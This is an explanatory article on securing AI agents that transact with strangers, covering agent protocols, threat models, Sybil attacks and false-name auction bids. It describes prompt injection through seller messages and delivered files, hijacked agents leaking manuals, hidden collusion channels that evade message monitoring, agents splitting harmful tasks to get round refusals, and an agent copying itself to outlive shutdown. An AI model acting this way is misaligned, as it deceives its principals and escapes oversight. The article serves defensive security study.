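# Security of AI agents that coordinate with strangers in open environments

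## Agents, counterparties and open environments

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts through tools to pursue a goal someone has given it. Most agents today work alone or with others that the same company installed. A growing number deal with agents that belong to someone else, sometimes a stranger, meaning that nobody has vetted the other agent and no one has authority over both. The security of these interactions is a new field, which studies what a dishonest or hostile party can gain by taking part and how the others can protect themselves.

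*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step using its tools (a browser, a database, a payment card), and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot that gives a single reply. It also means that anything that comes back from outside, including another party's words, shapes what the agent does next.

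An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is another agent it deals with that acts for a different principal. A firm's travel agent has a counterparty when it negotiates with an airline's agent, but not when it passes a receipt to the same firm's expenses agent.

Agents coordinate when each chooses its actions partly based on what the others do or will probably do. Coordination requires neither goodwill nor conversation. A buyer and a seller who haggle are coordinating on a price, though each wants a different one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' plain-language summary of the Gradient study, includes an example in which two sellers' agents watch each other's prices and match every increase, so both prices rise without the agents exchanging a message.

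Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. The Australian summary describes an example from a public experiment in which several agents shared files. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had been corrupted, and they dropped their other work to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. No attacker was involved, but one who understood the mechanism could have caused the same disruption just by creating the file.

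### Closed, federated and open systems

A principal's protection depends on the rules that bind the agents that meet. In a closed system, one party chooses and configures every agent and can remove any of them. For example, ServiceNow, a maker of business software, sells an orchestrator agent that coordinates specialised agents across a company's departments. The company can turn off any agent that misbehaves.

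In a federated system, agents answer to different principals who have accepted common rules. Reid and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Its contributors use different coding agents to write much of the code under a shared licence and contribution agreement, and its maintainers review the submissions. The maintainers can reject work from a contributor's agent but cannot reconfigure the agent itself.

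An open, or permissionless, environment is one that agents can enter without approval and where no single authority governs them all. The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, has run frontier agents in such an environment for more than a year. The agents were told to contact agents outside the village, so they built a public code repository as a meeting point, added files that other programs could read, and listed themselves in directories that agents populate, such as Mycelnet. Nobody screens those who respond through these channels.

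The labels describe the relation between two agents, not their software. An OpenClaw agent that writes code for the OpenClaw project works in a federated system. Another OpenClaw agent, which checks its owner in for a flight and argues with customer-service systems across the web, has no list of acceptable counterparties. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, distinguish only between closed systems under unified control and open ones in which agents from many developers meet. They say open systems need common protocols, a way to register and find agents, vetting of resources, and governance. This coarser division doesn't show whether anyone has the authority to expel an agent that cheats, which matters to its victims.

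Open dealing between agents is still uncommon in business. In conversations with companies in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found mostly internal agents whose output people or software can check, and tightly limited agents that face customers. Even when an agent negotiates, the other side may be human, as when agents from the company Pactum bargain with Walmart's suppliers. The same study says that an organisation enters an open environment by choosing to operate there. This seems inconsistent with its own warning about customer service, because a company may build a help desk for human customers and still end up dealing with a counterparty it knows nothing about if a customer sends an agent instead.

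### The protocols in outline

Agents from different makers need shared formats before they can do business. Four matter most here.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to connect to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company database. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers messages between agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched A2A in April 2025. The first stable version, which supports signed cards, followed in March 2026, and in August the protocol moved to the foundation, where MCP is also a project. More than 150 organisations back A2A, but that figure does not measure how many agents use it to work with strangers. In one of the foundation's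 main examples, Huawei uses A2A to link its phone assistant to agents inside apps on its own platform, which is closer to a federated system than an open one.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was handing AP2 to the alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. It also released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy while its principal is absent, on instructions the principal approved beforehand. AP2 is not yet a finished standard. The FIDO Alliance describes it as part of an initial foundation for specifications that a working group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing.

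x402 builds the payment itself into an ordinary web request. As Unchained's *x402 Foundation Joins Linux Foundation With Backing From Google, Microsoft and Amazon* explains, the server answers a request with the web's long-dormant status code 402, "Payment Required", and its terms. The client then settles in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that Coinbase had completed its transfer of the protocol to a new x402 Foundation with 40 members, and that the standard supports cards as well.

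The set of open standards is still changing. In October, PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reported that another was in preparation, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among the companies involved. Agents are already making purchases. Mastercard's Agent Pay opened in Australia in January 2026 to holders of certain bank cards, and it lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase.

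Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it is still unclear who or what is on the other end of an agent's transaction, and how anyone could confirm it. He has a stake in this claim because his organisation writes standards meant to solve the problem, but an ordinary purchase supports it.

### Hiring a translator

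Suppose a small manufacturer needs a product manual in Japanese, but nobody at the firm reads Japanese. The owner gives an agent a $1,000 budget and tells it to hire a translation agent, though the firm has never dealt with one before.

The buyer's agent begins by searching a registry, a directory of agents and tools. An adversary can fill the listings with its own entries, use the name of a respected seller, or word its description to rank first in the search. There may be no human curator to object. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of servers offering MCP tools that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship is not evidence of bad intent, but the increase suggests that a directory can quickly fill with entries no person has read.

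Next the agent checks who the candidate is. It fetches the agent card and looks for a signature, because, as the Agentic AI Foundation tells developers, "An unsigned agent card is a suggestion". A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular cryptographic key signed the card, but not that the holder can translate. To judge that, the agent looks up a reputation score, which is computed from reports about past dealings. Infrastructure for such look-ups is at an early stage. MIT's Project NANDA, for example, is building a registry with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and incident counts. Because other agents supply the reports behind a score, the adversary can create many identities that praise one another or disparage an honest competitor.

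The two agents then exchange messages about length, format and deadline. The buyer's agent receives everything the seller sends as text, and a language model cannot reliably tell information from a command. The seller might ask the agent to forward its owner's full instructions "for quality control". If the agent complies, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text that an agent receives as data but treats as an instruction. The manual is also a target because it may describe a product that is not on sale yet. A seller who only wants that information can get it from the sample pages without winning the contract.

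Bargaining gives the seller a reason to find out that the buyer's ceiling is $1,000. The seller can hint at other customers, invent a deadline or claim work it has not done. Reid and colleagues also describe a slower strategy, last-mile betrayal, in which an agent deals honestly for a while and defects when the stakes are highest. For example, a seller might translate ten short leaflets well to be trusted with a large manual, then cheat on the manual.

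When the buyer's agent pays, an adversary might substitute its own payment address, bill twice, or take the money and disappear. A mandate can prove that the owner allowed the purchase, but that doesn't show the purchase was sound. Once money or data reaches another organisation, the buyer cannot take it back alone. It has to rely on the seller's cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which work at human speed.

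In the last step, the buyer's agent receives the work. The file may be fluent but wrong, stop halfway, or contain hidden instructions for the next agent that opens it. Since nobody at the firm can read the file, the buyer's agent might hire a second agent to check it, which means repeating the same steps with another stranger.

The seller is also at risk, because a buyer can refuse to pay for good work or threaten a bad review to get a discount.

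### Four kinds of troublesome counterparty

A "bad seller" can be faulty, self-interested, deceptive or malicious, and each type calls for a different remedy. A faulty counterparty fails without anyone gaining, as when its model misreads the file or its server crashes. Checks and retries usually help. A self-interested counterparty says nothing false but looks after its own principal. It charges as much as it can, keeps its lowest acceptable price private, and rushes the dull chapters if the contract lets it. Competition and careful contract terms protect the buyer here. A deceptive counterparty gains by making the buyer believe something untrue, so the buyer needs evidence for its claims. A malicious counterparty gains from the buyer's loss. It may try to get paid without doing the work, obtain the confidential manual, or take control of the buyer's agent, so the buyer has to limit what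 it can lose.

All but the faulty one are strategic counterparties, meaning they choose their actions for their own gain, whether or not they break a rule. An adversary is a strategic counterparty that gains from making another agent or a group fail and that adapts to defences.

The distinction between deceptive and malicious counterparties is the hardest to draw, since most fraud involves lying. One workable test is whether the seller would still want the job, at a fair price, if the buyer knew everything. By this test, a translation agent that lies about its experience is deceptive because it would still want the work, while an agent that takes the job only to steal from the buyer is malicious.

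A seller's agent that promises "superb" Japanese is exaggerating, which is ordinary for a self-interested party. If it claims a certification it knows it lacks, it is deceptive. But language models also fabricate facts and misstate their own confidence, so the false claim may be an error, which would make the seller faulty rather than deceptive. The label must describe what the agent does, not what its principal intends, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a principal can commit to fair dealing while its agent arrives at a deceptive strategy at run time, without instructions and without the principal's knowledge.

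Suppose an outsider plants instructions in a reputable translation company's agent that make it copy every manual it receives to a third party. The company is a victim, its signature is valid, and its good reviews are true. For the buyer, though, the agent is malicious as long as the outsider controls it. The company's innocence should matter later, when someone decides who is liable.

A seller that never delivers is harder to classify, because non-delivery fits all four kinds and looks the same to the buyer in each case. The agent may have crashed. It may have found better-paid work and accepted the penalty for cancelling. It may have promised capacity it didn't have, hoping to catch up. Or its operator may have set it up to collect advance payments.

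Reid and colleagues regard this confusion as characteristic of open environments, where agents lose the ability to tell a coordination failure from an attack. They cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. A market differs from a parlour game in that a buyer can demand references or pay in instalments. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that an agent will spot a liar from conversation alone. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first. Following that advice to the limit would leave the manual untranslated, but the buyer can decide which attacks it means to withstand.

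### What a threat model states

A threat model is a written statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and position. Any claim that a system is secure holds only relative to a threat model.

In the translation job, the attacker's goal might be to take the $1,000, obtain the contents of the manual, or ruin a rival seller, and each goal leads to different behaviour. An attacker who wants the manual will readily offer a low price. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the buyer, including its budget, the model it runs on, and its rules for choosing a seller. If the buyer's agent always picks the cheapest seller above a certain score, an attacker who knows this rule can aim to score just above the cutoff and charge the least. Resources are money, computing power, time, and the number of identities the attacker can run. Position is the attacker's place in the transaction.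 The attacker may be the seller, a reviewer, the operator of the registry, or someone who can alter messages in transit.

A defence that works against one attacker can be useless against another. Properly checking the signature on an agent card protects against an outsider who tampers with the card in transit, but not against a seller who signs its own card with its own key and never delivers.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want threat models for agents to be much wider than this. They would include anything that can affect the agents, including the people who supervise them, the supply of models and code, and the institutions around them. This is reasonable, because a fraudster who cannot fool the buyer's agent can still try to fool the owner by phone. But a threat model that includes every attacker does not help a firm decide where to direct limited effort, and a firm with $1,000 at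 stake has to leave some threats out.

In an open environment, an attacker who spends $50,000 on a false history to win a job can use the same history against a thousand buyers, at $50 per buyer. A security analysis that considers only one buyer might ignore this attacker, because spending $50,000 to deceive a single buyer makes no sense.

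## How the threats differ between closed and open systems

Suppose the manufacturer had set up its own translation agents instead of hiring a stranger's agent. One translates the manual, another checks the Japanese against the original, and another lays out the pages. The firm installed them all, so it knows which model each runs on and which files it can open. If the checker starts approving bad translations, an employee can read its messages, switch it off and replace its model. The firm can do almost none of this with a translation agent it found in a registry.

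The argument that open systems need a different kind of security starts from this contrast, and it has three premises:

1. In a closed system, one party knows how many agents there are, who runs them and how they work, and it can inspect, stop and repair them.
2. The standard defences each rely on one or more of these powers.
3. An open environment removes the powers.

If all this is right, the defences fail in an open environment unless something replaces the missing power.

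### What each defence relies on

Voting relies on knowing how many agents take part. If a firm runs three checkers and accepts the majority verdict, one broken checker cannot decide the outcome. Among strangers, the same rule counts identities, and one party may control most of them, which is called a Sybil attack. The classical limits on how many Byzantine (arbitrarily faulty or malicious) agents a group can tolerate also assume that the group's size is known.

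Permissions and audit trails depend on knowing who runs each agent. In a closed system, a firm can keep its layout agent out of the customer database and trace a bad page to the agent that produced it. Reid and colleagues point out that where nobody issues identities, an agent can cheat one counterparty and present itself to the next as a different agent. Expelling a cheat then does little, because it can return under another name.

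Testing before use relies on knowing how an agent works. The firm can give its checker a thousand sample pages and expect the same model, with the same instructions, to do the real job. A stranger's agent may do well on the samples and then badly on the contract. One demonstration proves that an agent can do something, but proving that it cannot would take exhaustive tests, and the agent may have reason to hide the ability. The firm can still test its own agent against imitation sellers, though the results depend on how well the firm guesses what real sellers are like.

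Monitoring agents requires access to them as they work. When a firm runs its own translation agent, its logs can record what the agent received and how it interpreted that input, so an engineer can find where a mistake began. If the firm instead buys the translation from an outside seller, the seller keeps the logs, and the firm sees only messages and a finished file.

Shutdown and repair require authority over the agent. The firm can end its conversation with a dishonest seller agent, but it can't stop that agent from approaching the next customer or fix what made it dishonest. Reid and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running after its owner has tried to retire it. In an open environment, no party has the authority to shut down every copy.

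| Power | Defence that relies on it | What its loss permits | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing how many agents take part | Majority votes, averaged ratings, limits per agent | One party votes or rates many times under different names | Credentials that tie each agent to a verified person or firm |
| Knowing who runs each agent | Permissions, audit trails, expulsion | A cheat comes back under a new name | Shared identity standards and an issuer that others trust |
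| Knowing how each agent works | Testing before use | An agent behaves well in trials and badly when the stakes rise | Small trial jobs; testing one's own agent against hostile imitations |
| Inspecting agents at work | Monitoring of logs and reasoning | Theft or deception goes unnoticed until the damage shows | Fixed message formats; checks on the delivered work |
| Stopping an agent | Shutdown, quarantine | A harmful agent moves on to other victims | Caps on what one's own agent may do or spend; halts that platforms agree to honour |
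| Repairing an agent and undoing its effects | Patches, restoring an earlier state | The fault recurs, and money or data stays lost | Instalments, escrow, insurance, contracts |

The argument covers only defences that act on the other party. A principal in an open environment still has all its powers over its own agent. If its software blocks payments above $1,000, the limit holds whether or not the seller is honest. This is why several entries in the last column are limits a buyer puts on itself.

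The substitutes can also interfere with one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that several governance proposals would give agents public cryptographic keys, which let one agent confirm another's identity. Colluding agents could use the same keys to authenticate messages hidden in ordinary text, making the collusion harder for outsiders to disrupt. A defender would have to decide whether unverified identities or collusion is the worse problem.

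### Who can still act

Reid and colleagues use the same division into closed, federated and open systems in their framework for Australia's AI Safety Institute, published in August 2026. The framework ranks systems in three tiers by the least governance that any two agents share, and trust has a different basis in each tier. In a closed system ("singular governance"), trust rests on provenance, because the organisation knows where every agent came from. Under federated governance, a shared framework mediates trust, while in open environments trust is either verified or absent.

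The tiers also differ in who can apply the controls. In a closed system, the deploying organisation can apply all of them. In a federated system, it shares the work with whoever runs the common framework, who can enforce the framework's rules through contracts and shared technical systems. In an open environment, much of the work depends on collective action, and at present it often doesn't get done.

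Reid and colleagues examine how four practices hold up across the tiers: attribution (working out which agent caused an outcome), authorisation, oversight and evaluation. An organisation can authorise its own agents in an open environment much as it did before. Attribution weakens far more, because a log entry is of little use if nobody can tie it to a particular agent. Oversight may weaken slowly, because trading agents can drift from plain language towards compressed formats that people cannot read, and no one is responsible for preventing this. Evaluation results go out of date. A booking agent might pass its tests in a marketplace with a handful of rivals, then six months later face dozens whose strategies have since adapted.

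An organisation that still wants to operate in an open environment has two options in this framework. One is to restrict its agent so that it follows a fixed procedure, answers only from approved documents, and has no tool that could cause serious harm. Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, has a shopping assistant of this kind, which can serve customers' agents as well as customers. The manufacturer could let its agent collect quotes and leave the choice and the payment to the owner. These limits make the agent less flexible, and flexibility may be the reason the owner wanted an agent.

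The alternative is to keep a capable, general-purpose agent and have it rely on voluntary shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, meaning that several independent authorities operate in one domain and none has authority over the others. The agent must connect to infrastructure it trusts, find other agents that follow the same standards, and verify that they do.

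Most of that infrastructure doesn't exist yet. The technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure websites and helped make them nearly universal. Credentials are also hard to revoke without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check one that it is no longer valid. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for long-running agents. No deployed reputation system meets the study's requirements for resisting fake identities and inflated praise. No one has set up a way to halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for using one.

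Reid and colleagues call the resulting agent designs polar opposites, but they recommend many of the same restrictions for both. They advise organisations that join shared infrastructure to cap their agents' actions and spending and to treat the output of remote tools as untrusted. For now, restricting agents is the only option that works without anyone else's cooperation.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

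Dealing only with agents that someone has certified as safe would not make up for the lost powers if, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue, safe agents can form an unsafe group. They therefore call security in multi-agent systems non-compositional. They attribute the problem to agents knowing different things, connections that amplify small disturbances, abilities that appear only in the group, and shared memory, which helps agents coordinate but which an attacker can corrupt.

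*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the claim for a minimal case. To illustrate it with the manufacturer's office, let *a* be the ability to read the unreleased manual, *b* the ability to send files outside the firm, and *c* a leak of the manual. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together give *c*. Neither an agent with only *a* nor an agent with only *b* can leak the manual, but the pair can if the firm connects them so that one can pass text to the other.

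The proof depends on the rule having two conditions. If every rule had only one, each could be drawn as an arrow from *x* to *y*, meaning that whoever has *x* can get *y*. If the pair could then reach *c*, a path of arrows would lead to it from an ability that one of the agents already held, so that agent could have reached *c* alone. A safety check based only on such arrows will therefore miss the leak.

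This result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. The owner of a closed system could also catch it by listing every agent's abilities and working out what they allow in combination. A firm has no such list for a stranger's agent, so even if it knows everything its own agent can do, it may be unable to tell what the two can do together.

A 2024 experiment by Jones and co-workers, described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, shows the effect with real models asked to generate code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was skilled but refused harmful requests, while a version of Llama 2 70B with its safeguards broken complied but was less skilled. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. When the experimenters gave the difficult parts of the task to Claude and the objectionable parts to Llama, the success rate was 43%. Both models are now old, and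 the Llama model was "safe" only in the sense that it lacked the skill to do the task alone.

Combining protocols can also create security problems. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a client that connects to one server, which forwards requests to a second without telling the client. Text that an attacker plants on the second server comes back through the first unfiltered. The client therefore trusts a server it didn't choose and has no way to check the chain of servers.

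Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that reading every message may not reveal harmful coordination, because agents can hide it in text that looks innocent. An owner with full control could have software reword each message to destroy hidden signals. When researchers tried this on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, the number of fully successful runs fell from 15 out of 50 to 4 with simple rewording and 3 with rewording that took account of context. Some hidden channels still survived. Even an owner who can inspect every message may therefore find that rewording them harms the agents' work too much to be practical.

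### Closed systems fail too

The first premise is easy to overstate, since an owner can have full control over a system and still end up with an unsafe one. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents harmful tasks written for single agents: 100 in a web browser, 160 in code generation and 44 on a desktop computer. They compared 13 configurations, including a single agent, keeping the tasks and scoring fixed while varying how the team divided its work, which agents could talk to each other, and what each agent could remember. The attacker was a user who controlled only the request.

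In the browser, a single agent running GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks. A planner that handed the work to one other agent completed 5%. A planner with two specialists completed 38%, and this team was also slightly better at harmless tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), so an owner who measured only performance would have chosen the more dangerous design. Hagag and colleagues think this happens because each specialist sees only an instruction to click a button or fill in a field, not the whole request, and the planner splits up the task without checking whether it should be done.

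No arrangement of agents was safest in every setting. In the browser, four specialist agents completed 31% of harmful tasks when a central planner routed everything, compared with 7% when they talked to each other directly, but direct contact cut success on harmless tasks to 81%. In code generation, the worst design was a chain of agents that designed, coded, reviewed and tested in turn, which completed 42.5% of harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for a single agent. Giving agents more access to reasoning and shared history produced a consistent improvement in only one of six combinations. The desktop results are harder to interpret because a rise from 4.5% to 9.1% means four tasks instead of two.

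The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% in the browser and completed none of the harmful coding tasks under any arrangement, while Qwen3-VL rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists. Better safety training may therefore remove much of the problem, although on the desktop even strong models did worse under simple delegation. Hagag and colleagues did not test prompt injection, hostile agents inside the team or dedicated safety monitors, so their percentages are not estimates of what happens among strangers.

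The experiment weakens the idea that control over every agent brings safety, but it also shows that control is useful, because the researchers could try 13 designs and discard the bad ones. A buyer in an open environment cannot rearrange the seller's team of agents, and may not know that the seller has one.

Closed systems can also be attacked through outside text. Most of them read emails, web pages or documents that other people wrote, and any of these can carry a prompt injection. Wibowo and Polyzos note that systems under central control assume trust between their agents, so an agent that picks up a hostile instruction may easily pass it on to others. In *Terrarium*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) built a testbed for tasks such as scheduling meetings, in which the experimenter configures every agent and can read all their messages on shared boards. They still found it necessary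 to model malicious agents, poisoned data and compromised communication, and their attacks included stealing data and blocking service. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works, concludes that security depends on how an adversary's influence crosses from one principal to another and what authority it can reach. On that view, a closed system that reads strangers' emails shares some of the risks of an open one.

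Owners also know less about their own agents than the premise assumes. According to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, most current deployments let agents log in with an employee's account or a general service account, so the records may not show which agent did what. Isolation can also fail. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another.

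The premise should therefore be weakened to say that the owner of a closed system can count, inspect, stop and repair its agents, whether or not it does so well. That is enough for the argument, because the owner can investigate a failure and then change the system. The argument still rests more on reasoning than on measurement. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that tested attacks and released code or other materials. Most of the evidence concerned single agents, and complex multi-agent threats received less coverage. The reviewers caution that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field. Open environments are also difficult to study because, as Nakamura and colleagues observe, results are harder to reproduce when even one component is outside the experimenter's control.

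### Intermediaries between strangers

One objection to the whole argument is that few agents will ever meet in a truly open environment, because they will deal through the same institutions that let people buy from strangers without inspecting them. Platforms vet sellers, card networks handle disputed payments, and courts enforce contracts.

The objection has force because replacements for the missing powers largely exist already for ordinary purchases from established merchants. Services such as Mastercard's Agent Pay bring agents' purchases inside a card network, and online marketplaces look for fake accounts and fake reviews by analysing account data and behaviour. If the translation agent sold through a marketplace that verified sellers, held the payment until delivery and banned cheats, the marketplace would restore several of the powers in the table. Reid and colleagues compare federated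 governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems and is routine because both sides follow shared international rules. These replacements are consistent with the argument, which is only that defences fail where nothing replaces the missing power.

Card networks, commercial platforms and courts only partly protect buyers in open systems. A card network can't tell whether a Japanese translation is any good or whether the seller kept a copy of the manual. A commercial platform can give identities to its own agents, but it has no incentive to do so for agents that people run on their own computers, and those agents have no comparable issuer. Few firms would sue a foreign seller over $1,000. An agent can also repeat a bad purchase many times before a person files the first complaint.

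Intermediaries are a good reason to keep an agent on a platform with real enforcement when one is available. But the agent may not stay there, because an agent with a browser can follow a link off the marketplace.

Open systems may also have security advantages. A central planner keeps a group consistent, but it is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that agents that coordinate locally can cope better when some of them fail, provided their way of reaching agreement withstands manipulation. A marketplace that screens every seller is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who corrupts the screening can reach every buyer at once, though buyers that can go elsewhere are less exposed.

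The other advantage of an open market is a wider choice of models. Agents built on the same model tend to miss the same errors, so Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models when several agents check each other's work. The manufacturer should be able to do this easily by hiring checkers from different sellers, but even different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Many sellers are also likely to rent their models from the same few companies, and a buyer in an open environment cannot verify which model a seller uses. A firm that hires three checkers may therefore get the same model three times, or unknowingly hire a single seller that uses three names.

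## False identities and collusion

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as several. For example, a seller might use three names to sell a firm three "independent" checks. The attack can work wherever someone counts names and assumes that each belongs to a different party. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined one blockchain where agents collect reviews. Among the reviews that claimed a proof of payment, it flagged 92.6% as Sybil.

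Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed in early 2026 how easily one person can create many identities. It advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read the site's database, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The site did not limit how fast anyone could register, so a short program could have created millions of agents. A person could also post as an "agent" with an ordinary web request.

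The ratio is an average, so a few owners may have run most of the agents. The 17,000 owners are accounts whose holders' identities nobody had checked, so the number of people may be lower still. Running 88 agents becomes an attack when others mistake 88 agreeing posts for the views of 88 parties. Tran (2026) warns in *Lessons from Moltbook* that a handful of operators could make a population look independent in this way. An attacker didn't have to register any agents, because the exposed database held the login keys of existing ones.

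### Why strangers cannot prove they are distinct

Moltbook had hardly any checks, but better checks would not have solved the whole problem. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a trusted issuer of identities, a computer that knows others only through their messages cannot be sure that two identities belong to different parties. This holds whether the computer runs its own tests or relies on the word of identities it has already accepted.

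Two parties can show a third that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. Suppose ten translation agents apply for work, and each must solve, within the same minute, a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest applicant, so an attacker whose machine is 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 applicants. If the buyer tests applicants one after another, an attacker with one laptop can pass as any number of agents by solving the puzzles in turn. Testing storage works a little better, since the buyer can ask each agent to hold a large file and keep requesting random pieces of it. But the file has to fill most of an honest agent's disk, which leaves little room for work.

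Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a group admits any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch, attackers who hold *q* identities can vouch for any number of others. There may be *q* attackers, or a few with the resources to pass that many tests. Even a weak attacker can do some damage if honest members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and *q* set at ten, it can present a different identity to each set of ten members and end up with 100 identities, each with enough members vouching for it.

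The conclusion would not hold if all parties had nearly the same resources, everyone tested every identity at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for any large system. They look even less realistic for AI agents, which run on anything from a laptop to a data centre and join at any time.

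The remaining option is a trusted issuer of identities, and Douceur pointed out that many systems implicitly rely on one. For example, a service that allows one account per network address depends on whoever allocates the addresses, so a change in the allocation rules can change its security.

Although the argument rules out a guarantee, a test can still be useful by limiting how many identities each attacker gets. If a group can withstand a third of its identities being hostile, and each attacker can pass as five members, it can withstand attackers numbering up to a fifteenth of its membership. Whether that is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

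*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that a buyer cannot, in general, tell whether agents' reports are independent by comparing them. Identical reports can come from independent observations, and very different reports can be rewordings of a single observation. For example, three checkers may flag the same mistranslation because each read the page, and one model run three times may describe it in three different ways.

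### Winning an auction under two names

False identities are useful even where nobody votes or writes reviews. An auctioneer is selling two goods, A and B, perhaps two consecutive hours on a computing cluster. It uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, which accepts the combination of bids with the highest total and charges each winner for the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

payment = (the most the others could get without this bidder) − (what the others get with it)

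If each bidder has one identity, no bidder can gain by lying about what the goods are worth to it. Suppose a rival bids 8 for a pair of goods that a buyer values at 10.

| Identity | Bid | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, bidding honestly | 10 for A and B together | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Buyer's false name 1 | 8 for A | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Buyer's false name 2 | 8 for B | 8 | 8 | 0 |

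The honest buyer pays 8 because the rival would otherwise have won the pair with its bid of 8. If the buyer instead bids 8 under each of two names, the accepted bids total 16 and beat the rival's. Without name 1, the best remaining outcome would be worth 8, either to the rival or to name 2. With name 1 present, name 2 still gets 8, so name 1 seems to take nothing from the others and pays nothing. The same holds for name 2, so the buyer gets both goods free. Lower bids save less. If each name bids 5, each pays 3, for a total of 6.

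*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gave the original version of this attack, in which a buyer facing a rival bid of 12 splits its bid between two names and pays 10. The attack can harm others besides the seller. In an example from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), a buyer values a pair of items at $80 and a rival values the pair at $100. The buyer loses if it bids honestly. If it uses two names and bids $80 for a different item under each, it wins both for a total of $40, and the pair goes to the buyer even though the rival values it more.

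The trick is risky. If a third bidder offers 7 for A alone in the first auction, name 1 has to pay 7, which would hurt a buyer that had bid far more than the goods were worth to it. An agent that can guess who else is bidding faces less risk.

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of goods can both remove the incentive to use false names and always give the goods to those who value them most. The VCG rule removes that incentive in some cases, such as when bidders treat the goods as substitutes, but people tend to auction combinations because some goods are worth more together. Selling two goods only as one lot makes a second name useless, but then two buyers who each want one of the goods can never both win.

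Bidders can also exploit identities that are easy to abandon, such as email addresses or agents. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a bidder that uses one identity to push out a rival, then abandons that identity without paying. The bidder's other identity gets the item the bidder wanted at a price of zero.

### What the remedies cost

The usual remedies make identities expensive or tie them to something scarce. All of them charge honest entrants as well.

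| Remedy | Cost to an honest entrant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for each identity | The fee, which is hardest on small newcomers | Any attack that earns more than the fees |
| Deposit | Money tied up, and trust in whoever holds it | Misconduct that nobody proves, after which the attacker gets the money back |
| Proof of work | Electricity and delay | Attackers with better hardware or hijacked machines |
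| Proof of personhood | A biometric scan or attendance in person | Rented credentials, and many agents behind one person |
| Binding to a verified principal | Documents, anonymity and dependence on an issuer | Shell companies, hired front men and stolen keys |

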